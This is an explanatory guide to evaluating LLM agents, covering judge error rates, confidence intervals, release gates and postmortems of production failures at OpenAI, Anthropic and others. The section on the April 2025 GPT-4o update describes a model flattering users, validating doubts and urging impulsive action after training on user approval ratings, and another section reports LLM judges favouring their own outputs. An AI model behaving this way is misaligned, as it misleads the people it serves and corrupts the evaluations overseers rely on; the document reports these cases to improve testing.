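| Bad replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

This judge agrees with the expert on 9,495 replies, or 95%. A judge that passed every reply would agree on 99%, so anyone choosing by overall agreement would pick it even though it catches no bad replies.

Only 90 of the better judge's 585 alarms are real, about 15%. If the alarms were used to block replies automatically, most of the blocked replies would be fine, but the alarms are quite useful for deciding what to read. The manager would find 90 of the 100 bad replies by reading the 585 flagged replies, whereas a random 585 would contain about six.

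Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranks the two judges correctly, with 0 for the judge that passes everything and 0.25 for the other. But kappa also depends on how common failures are. With the same error rates, the second judge would score 0.85 on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies. The TPR and TNR don't depend on how common failures are, because each uses only good or only bad replies.

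In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences. Raw agreement with the experts was 79 to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can't account for the whole gap, because 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of at least 0.70 if the labels were evenly split. Their agreement figure also leaves out the pairs that experts called ties, which may account for much of the rest.

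### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Once the shop knows its judge's two error rates, it can estimate the true share of good replies from the share that the judge passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's passes consist of good outputs that it recognised and bad ones that it missed:

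$$p = \theta \cdot TPR + (1-\theta)(1-TNR)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + TNR - 1}{TPR + TNR - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 replies, so *p* = 0.90. With a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80, the corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.75, or about 93%. This is higher than the raw rate because good replies are so common that the 5% the judge wrongly fails (about 47 replies) outnumber the 20% of bad replies it wrongly passes (about 13).

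With a worse agent, the raw score would be too high instead of too low. If only half the replies were good, this judge would pass 57.5% of them. The score would also make changes look smaller than they are, because a real fall of ten percentage points would lower it by only 7.5 points.

The formula assumes that the expert's labels are right and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the labelled ones. The proportion of good replies can differ between the two sets, so the shop can use a test set in which half the replies are bad. The judge must also be better than chance, because as TPR + TNR approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

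Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate can be very uncertain. For the shop's 1,000 replies and 80 labelled test examples, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value 95% of the time) from about 86% to 100%. Grading another 10,000 replies would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 40 good examples to estimate the TPR from. The shop could narrow the interval by using about five good examples for each bad one, but it would then know much less about how well the judge catches failures.

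The manager could instead grade 80 randomly chosen replies and skip the judge. If 75 passed, the interval would run from about 86% to 97%, which is narrower. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. A judge's main advantage for the shop is that it can grade every later version of the agent without another 80 labels from the manager.

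That advantage depends on the error rates staying the same when the agent changes, and they may not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers (TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.09) and better on Qwen's (0.38).

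Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was better. Another method, which starts from the human-labelled average and uses the judge only to refine it, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. After a change of model, the shop should therefore have the manager label some of the new agent's replies before reusing the old error rates. No formula will make the comparison trustworthy if the judge is poor on either version.

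### Position, length and self-preference

Some judge errors follow known patterns. One is position bias, a tendency to choose the answer in a particular position when comparing two. Dana's judge grades one reply, so this bias doesn't affect it, but it would matter if the shop showed a judge the old and new agents' replies side by side. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly balanced, while Qwen 3 8B, the worst of the 21 judges, was off by 19 percentage points.

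Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were also almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs again (reliability 0.992 out of 1). Like the 98.2% in Im's study, this consistency is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. The shop can run every pair in both orders and record a tie if the winning answer changes.

Automated judges' preference for longer answers seems to be a smaller problem than it was. Norman and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which this preference accounted for 20 to 40% of the variance in judges' scores. In their own tests, the correlation between extra length and a favourable verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They used one prompt on general English-language benchmarks, so the result may not hold for other tasks. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) examined length in simulated customer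 complaints, with GPT-5 as the judge. It reports that length most clearly affected scores for how the agent treated the customer, and interprets wordiness there as a sign of poor communication. A judge grading customer-service replies may therefore penalise long ones.

The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output, is more divided. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the writing. Detailed grading criteria may not remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in 12 judges that graded health and coding answers against written criteria, and the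 bias was greater for longer answers.

A judge might, however, prefer its own answers because they are better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews studies that control for quality, and this preference shrinks in several of them. In one study, 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. Some studies also find that judges favour models from the same family, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

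In at least one business setting, a judge model did well despite grading answers from its own model family. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus to grade answers to retail questions, including answers from Qwen models. Its grades very closely matched those of three human annotators. Two judge models from other companies then regraded all 16,800 answers, and the comparison showed no significant bias towards Qwen.

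The task may partly explain the difference from Im's results, since a judge can hardly match human opinion on a question where humans disagree. The retail annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.975 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two people). Im's two labellers reached a kappa of only 0.31 on whether the agent had complied with the policy, even after a meeting to align their criteria.

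hamel.dev considers it usually fine to use the same model for the agent and the judge, because deciding whether a reply has one specific fault is a different task from writing it. That is reasonable if the shop measures the judge's TNR on replies from the model it actually uses, since a judge that was lenient towards its own model's mistakes would have a low TNR there. Published rankings of judges are a poor substitute for this test. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-best kappa of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures preferences, and the second-worst on JudgeBench, which measures whether answers are correct.

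### Good work that graders fail

Graders can also be too strict, as they were on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account from the team that ran the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. About two-thirds of that rise came from replacing the team's scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and runs its steps) with a less restrictive one, which brought the score to 78%. The other 17 percentage points came from correcting the grading on eight tasks and removing one that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

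The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. These faults were easy to miss when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored about 20% and few got far enough to expose them. A company whose agent has improved a lot may similarly find that many of its remaining failures are caused by faulty tests.

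Code that checks final records can make the same kind of mistake. In Im's study, the benchmark's code marked 9 of the 55 conversations that people had found fully correct as failures. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result. The test marked this as a failure because its author had not foreseen that solution. According to hamel.dev, checks that code can make directly need no human labels. Code can check whether the database contains a $42 refund without them, but someone still has to confirm that $42 is the only acceptable outcome.

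Missing evidence can also make a model reject good work. In another part of Im's study, a model had to approve changes before the agent made them. It rejected one legitimate change to an order five times, and from the second time on it objected that nobody had confirmed the order's status. The status was in the order record, at character 950, but the checking program had cut each message off after 800 characters. hamel.dev advises giving a judge only the parts of a trace that it needs. This is sensible if someone selects those parts by relevance, but a cut at a fixed length may remove evidence the judge needs.

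Anthropic doesn't take an eval score at face value until someone has examined the eval and read some transcripts. The refunds manager should read a sample of passes as well as the failures. Reading only the failures uncovers only the grading mistakes that lowered the score. Correcting them raises the score, while improper refunds that the graders passed still count as successes.

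## What does a pass rate show, and when should it block a release?

Suppose the refund agent passes 180 of the 200 cases in the shop's golden set, or 90%. After a change to its prompt, it passes 174, or 87%. The same drop in production would mean another 1,500 conversations going wrong each month. But an unchanged agent could easily produce both scores, so the shop needs to know how much a pass rate varies by chance before it blocks the new prompt.

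### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test cases as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible cases. The pass rate *p* on *n* cases then estimates the rate for the whole pool, with a standard error (roughly, the typical size of the estimate's error) of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A 90% pass rate on 200 cases has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, in each direction, so it runs from 86% to 94%. This assumes that the cases are independent and the grades are correct.

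The formula works less well on small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evals whose true pass rates they knew. With 100 cases, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails on a perfect score, giving 100% plus or minus zero for 20 passes out of 20. The researchers recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is nearly as easy to calculate. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 180 out of 200, it runs from 85% to 93%, which is close to the usual formula's result.

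### When nothing fails

An agent can pass every conversation in a random sample of traffic and still fail in many others. If it fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that 200 random ones contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. For the refund agent, that is 750 of its 50,000 monthly conversations. The general version, which medical researchers call the rule of three, is that after *n* random trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, using the kind of adjustment that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes, the limit for 200 conversations rises to about 2.3%. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand at 95% confidence, the shop would need 3,000 random conversations with no failures.

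*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. A count of zero from an automated grader needs the same check, because the grader may miss failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the 1.5% upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.9%.

Two hundred passes on a curated set put no upper limit on failures in live traffic, because staff chose the cases and engineers then worked on the agent until it passed them. Live traffic may include a common request that nobody added to the set. The ±4-point margin around a 90% score also describes, at best, other cases that staff might have written in the same way.

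### How many cases it takes to detect a fall

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the shop tested each version on its own random set of cases, detecting a fall from 90% to 87% would take

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.87 \times 0.13}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

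cases per version. With 200 cases per version, the smallest fall it could reliably detect is about ten points, from 90% to 80%.

The number of test cases needed to detect a change depends heavily on the starting pass rate, because results vary most when the rate is near 50%. Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version for a five-point difference. That is enough to detect a rise from 90% to 95%, which takes about 430 cases, but not a fall from 90% to 85%, which takes about 680. A regression suite that normally passes almost every case needs only about 420 to detect a three-point fall from 99% to 96%.

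The shop can do much better by running both versions on the same cases. A case that both versions pass, or both fail, contributes nothing to the difference between them, so the uncertainty comes only from cases where their results differ. If the old version passes and the new one fails on a share *b* of cases, and the reverse happens on a share *c*, the number needed is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

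Each row below is a three-point fall:

| Old passes, new fails | Old fails, new passes | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | 8.7% | 1,770 |
| 8% | 5% | 1,130 |
| 5% | 2% | 600 |
| 3% | 0% | 250 |

In the first row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so testing both on the same cases has no benefit. A small prompt edit usually leaves most results unchanged, so it belongs nearer the bottom of the table.

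Miller recommends this paired comparison, calculates in an example that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and so advises that new evals have at least 1,000. The example uses a variance of 1/9 because of an arithmetic error. Its assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 730. Miller also assumes that scores don't vary between runs, which is unrealistic for an agent.

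Suppose that in the shop's own comparison, the new prompt failed 13 cases that the old one passed, and passed 7 that the old one failed. The net change is −3 points, with a 95% interval from −7.4 to +1.4, so the new prompt may be a good deal worse or slightly better.

### Cases that resemble each other

These calculations count every case as separate evidence. That is wrong if the shop wrote twenty original cases and had a model reword each one ten times, because an agent that fails one version of Dana's request will probably fail the others.

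Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school maths problems generated from templates. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation across samples of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten problems each. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

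Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases from each source and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for the maths templates. If the shop's reworded cases were equally alike, the design effect would be 7.7, its 200 cases would be equivalent to about 26 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 4 points to more than 11. For coding tasks from the same software project, *ρ* was typically only 0.037, which would make the shop's 200 cases equivalent to 150 independent ones. The shop can estimate its own *ρ* from earlier results. Its reworded cases are probably closer to the maths templates, so 20 new original cases would add more information than another 200 rewordings.

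### Repeated attempts

An agent's score also changes when it repeats the same cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for twelve coding-agent set-ups, each run ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst scores from a single set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero did not remove the variation, and it lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that lowers the temperature only for its tests may therefore be testing a different agent from the one its customers use.

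*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a statistically significant difference between two single runs can't establish that one agent is better, because one run of each agent doesn't show how much its score varies. Repeating each case reduces this noise, but with diminishing returns. In an example from Miller, where the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, two attempts per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Five attempts at each of 200 cases are therefore not equivalent to one attempt at each of 1,000. Repeated attempts are more useful if the shop only wants to know whether the new prompt is worse on these 200 cases, since the choice of cases then adds no uncertainty.

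A team that runs each case several times can report pass@k and pass^k as well as an average. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Pass@k suits a tool that can try several solutions and keep the one that works. Pass^k is more relevant to the shop, because a customer who has received the wrong refund can't discard it and keep a better attempt. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. If the shop's agent handles requests about cracked kettles correctly 75% of the time, there is the same 42% chance that three customers who write in about one all get the right refund.

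Raising the average score to the power *k* gives the wrong answer when some cases are harder than others. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only 0.5% of them on all five attempts. The actual figure was 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The shop therefore has to calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results.

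### An average can hide a regression

Commey's prompt experiment shows what a single average can hide. It compared five prompts: a plain baseline, the baseline with a short wrapper telling the model to follow instructions, the baseline with generic rules added to the user's message, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance written to avoid conflicting with the task. Commey ran each prompt on two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three sets of 30 cases. The sets tested producing data in a strict format, answering questions about supplied documents, and following instructions. Each model answered each case once per prompt, at temperature zero, and code graded the answers. A case passed only if every check passed.

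| Qwen 2.5, cases passed | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full prompt | Compatible guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction (30) | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Document questions (30) | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions (30) | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Total (90) | 50 | 48 | 48 | 65 | 69 |

The generic rules barely changed the total, although they added 18 passes on one task and removed 17 on another. The total looks even more misleading for the full prompt, because it rose from 56% to 72% while the score on document questions fell from 87% to 53%. A release rule based on the total would have approved the full prompt.

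Sets of 30 cases can support only the larger of these findings. The Wilson intervals for 26 and 9 passes are 70–95% and 17–48%, which don't overlap. A fall this large would be hard to attribute to chance even if the 15 document cases generated from templates added no information. Llama's fall on the same task, from 19 passes to 16 under the full prompt, has overlapping intervals of 46–78% and 36–70%, so it only weakly supports Commey's conclusion that document questions are especially fragile. The checks looked only for citation marks and expected words, not for whether a source supported the answer. The experiment shows that a generic improvement can cause a serious regression, but because one author wrote the prompts, cases and checks, it doesn't show how often this happens.

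Averaging individual checks has a similar effect. Under the generic rules, Qwen passed 51% of the checks on document questions but only 30% of the cases. For Dana, if four checks each pass 97% of the time, the share of cases that pass all four could be anywhere from 88%, if the failures never coincide, to 97%, if they always do.

### A release gate, step by step

A release gate is a rule that blocks a change when eval results fall below a set level. For the refund agent, it might work like this:

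1. A change to the model, prompt, retrieval step, tools or configuration starts the gate. It also runs every week, in case the supplier has changed something without notice.
2. The test program runs the current and new versions on the same golden set, with the same graders and three attempts per case.
3. Code checks for severe errors: a wrong amount, a refund before the identity check, or a change to another customer's records. One failure in any attempt blocks the release.
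4. The program compares the two versions on checks that tolerate some noise, such as the judge's verdict on clarity, separately for each type of request. The shop has decided in advance to accept a fall of up to three points.
5. The gate returns pass, fail or inconclusive, and a person reads the traces behind anything other than a pass.

The third result in step 5, "inconclusive", comes from *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which argues that a test without enough evidence should not have to choose between pass and fail. The new version passes if the whole confidence interval is above −3 points and fails if the whole interval is below. The shop's interval of −7.4 to +1.4, from one attempt per case, includes −3, so its result is inconclusive. With that much disagreement between runs, even an unchanged agent would usually get an inconclusive result. If all 20 disagreements came from chance variation,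 five attempts per case would narrow the margin from 4.4 points to about 2, which is enough for a three-point limit to work.

The rule against any severe error will also block an unchanged agent fairly often. Suppose 60 cases have severe checks, each case is run three times, and the agent makes a severe error once in 200 attempts. It then has a 41% chance of completing all 180 attempts without a severe error. The blocks still catch real errors. If the shop can't accept that error rate, it probably needs a guardrail that makes the error impossible, such as payment code that refuses any refund before the identity check.

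False alarms come mostly from the noisy checks, especially when there are many of them. If twenty independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged agent would trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence from each check reduces false alarms, but the checks will then miss smaller regressions.

Rerunning a failed case after an alarm until it passes weakens the shop's standard. Software engineers often do this with flaky, or inconsistent, tests, to which Huo and colleagues compare tests of agents. But a case that the agent handles correctly only half the time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Retrying therefore replaces the shop's standard with pass@3, although Dana doesn't get three attempts. The shop should set the number of attempts beforehand and count them all, or use a sequential test, which has a statistical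 rule for when to stop. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%.

Cost limits how much certainty a gate can provide. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in one scenario's pass rate takes about 100 runs, so 50 scenarios would take 5,000 runs, or $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents that cost $5 to $15 a run. Most teams will be able to detect small changes only across groups of cases, and only large changes in any single case.

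### A gate in use

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working release gate for a marketing assistant that had not yet launched. Every change merged into the main code started a test run, which typically took about seven minutes. To pass, a version had to complete at least 80% of tasks, keep context in at least 90% of research conversations, pass at least 95% of safety tests, cite a source in at least 80% of answers that needed one, and deliver at least 95% of responses within 15 seconds. A narrow miss put the release on hold for a person to review, and a score below 70% of its target meant rejection.

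Over four weeks, the gate approved 36 of 38 runs and rejected two. Both rejected runs had completed all their tasks, but only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Their four quality scores averaged about 87%, so a gate based on that average could have let them through.

The study is weaker evidence that the gate catches regressions. The gate rejected the first two runs and none after them. The agent completed 98% of tasks on average, so a fall to 82% would still have met the 80% threshold. A fixed minimum tests whether a version is acceptable, so detecting a decline requires a comparison with the previous version. Two people also graded 60 of the cases, and the gate's verdicts agreed poorly with theirs (kappa of 0.17 and 0.00). Some of the disagreement was about speed, which the graders couldn't see. But an LLM judge also rejected 9 of the 40 cases that the gate had passed,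 for faults such as invented product features.

Because some regressions will pass any gate, Commey recommends giving a new version only 5 to 10% of traffic for the first 24 to 48 hours and restoring the old one if results get worse. For the refund agent, that is about 80 to 330 conversations. A sample that size would probably reveal a severe fault, but probably not a three-point fall.

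## Why do systems that pass their evals fail in production?

A release gate can block only the faults that its evals detect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of changes that passed their checks but gave customers worse results. Their products are far larger than a refund agent, but the companies relied on similar checks: test sets, small trials with real users, and staff testing before release.

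### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this version as noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. For example, when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025).

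The update combined several changes that had individually looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In this stage of training, reward signals score the model's responses, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. Users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

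Before the release, the offline evals of skills such as maths, coding and chat generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and examined their ratings, preferences and usage. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The safety evals that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No deployment eval tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed an eval for it in 2022.

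OpenAI writes that some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report a more specific warning. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had already identified the fault but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it.

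Users began complaining right away. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says the episode lasted about three and a half days. The restored version was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who quote chief executive Sam Altman blaming "the last couple of" updates. A gate that only compares each version with the previous one can't detect a fault that both share.

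OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evals to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Customers can also get worse answers even when nobody has retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025, all in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models.

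| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix on 4 September, on most platforms by 16 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes vanished from the options | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, depending on the model |

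The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That share is higher than 16% because coding sessions involve many messages. If 1% of messages went to the wrong server at random, someone who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of being affected. In practice, a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

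Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evals, spot checks by engineers, and "canary" releases, which give a change to a small group first. None of these revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a grade for the final result would not show the mistake. Anthropic also writes that it relied too heavily on noisy evals.

Customers started complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The word-selection fault was especially hard to reproduce because it could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

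Anthropic promised evals that better distinguish a working server setup from a broken one, continuous quality evals on its production systems, and better tools for investigating user reports. It also added a test for unexpected characters.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next spring, Claude Code users began to complain again. This time the models and servers were working normally, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around them.

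On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal evals, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less capable. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

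The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete the earlier reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

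Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One of them showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

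The overlap made the decline look broad and inconsistent, because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its evals or its own use of the product. A week before the last repair, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, had published an analysis in which Claude read fewer files before editing code and made more mistakes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning.

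The symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match Anthropic's later explanation, but the dates fit less well. The analysis dates the shift to late February and early March, so it may have begun before the first of the three changes.

Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evals for each model on every change to the system prompt. It also promised a trial period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable. Its 2025 promises had mainly concerned the servers, where it immediately ruled out a fault in 2026. Continuous tests of the servers would not have revealed a bug in the program that customers use to reach them.

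### Why the evals missed these faults

The three incidents involve six causes, and some of the faults had more than one.

| Cause | Example | Possible equivalent in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the behaviour | ChatGPT's flattery | The agent talks customers out of valid claims |
| The tested system differed from the live one | Anthropic staff using a different version of Claude Code | Some live requests retrieve last year's policy |
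| The tests never entered the relevant state | Sessions idle for over an hour | A customer replies the next day and the agent has lost the order details |
| The effect was too small to detect | The routing error at 0.8% of requests | One more wrong refund per thousand conversations |
| Changes were harmless alone but harmful together | The combined training changes to GPT-4o | A shorter prompt and a new tool each work, but together they make the agent skip the identity check |
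| Someone overrode a warning or accepted a measured loss | Testers' unease about GPT-4o; lower effort in Claude Code | A manager accepts more errors in return for faster replies |

Some behaviours go unmeasured because nobody would think to test for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No eval pointed to the change. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and when OpenAI searched for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked to include it. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit had also spread to responses without that personality.

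Code can easily count mentions of goblins once someone has noticed them, but noticing them requires reading traces, which is also how a golden set starts. The failure to catch sycophancy was more avoidable, because OpenAI already knew of the risk and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, had begun work on evals for it. It mainly needed to finish one and add it to the release process.

Even a good test can mislead if it runs on a different system from the one customers use. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that after complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, engineers moved the whole company onto the set-up that customers used. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. When they ran evals separately on each type of hardware, some older machines performed slightly worse, so they took those machines out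 of service. They also found a bug, affecting less than 0.25% of sessions, that could make the agent change language mid-answer.

The investigation still missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes how the public version of Codex removed settings that some programs need to find their software libraries. This happened before Codex's logging started, and it affected only certain computers. The programs kept running, but one of Fitch's test calculations took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. The fault shipped on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in January 2026, after Fitch reported the cause. It mostly affected speed rather than the quality of answers, but internal tests could miss a quality fault in the same way if it were confined to the public version.

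Test inputs can also differ from live ones. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that checks whether a suspicious string in a program is a real password or key. Real code can contain several suspicious strings, and the model may give a plausible explanation of the wrong one, so a test with only one string is easier. GitHub therefore kept the extra strings in its tests. The system cut false alarms by 95% on that data. GitHub treated this result as grounds for a live experiment, not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

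A test can also use the right system and realistic inputs but stop too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes driverless cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. A test that ended when the car stopped would have marked this behavior as a pass.

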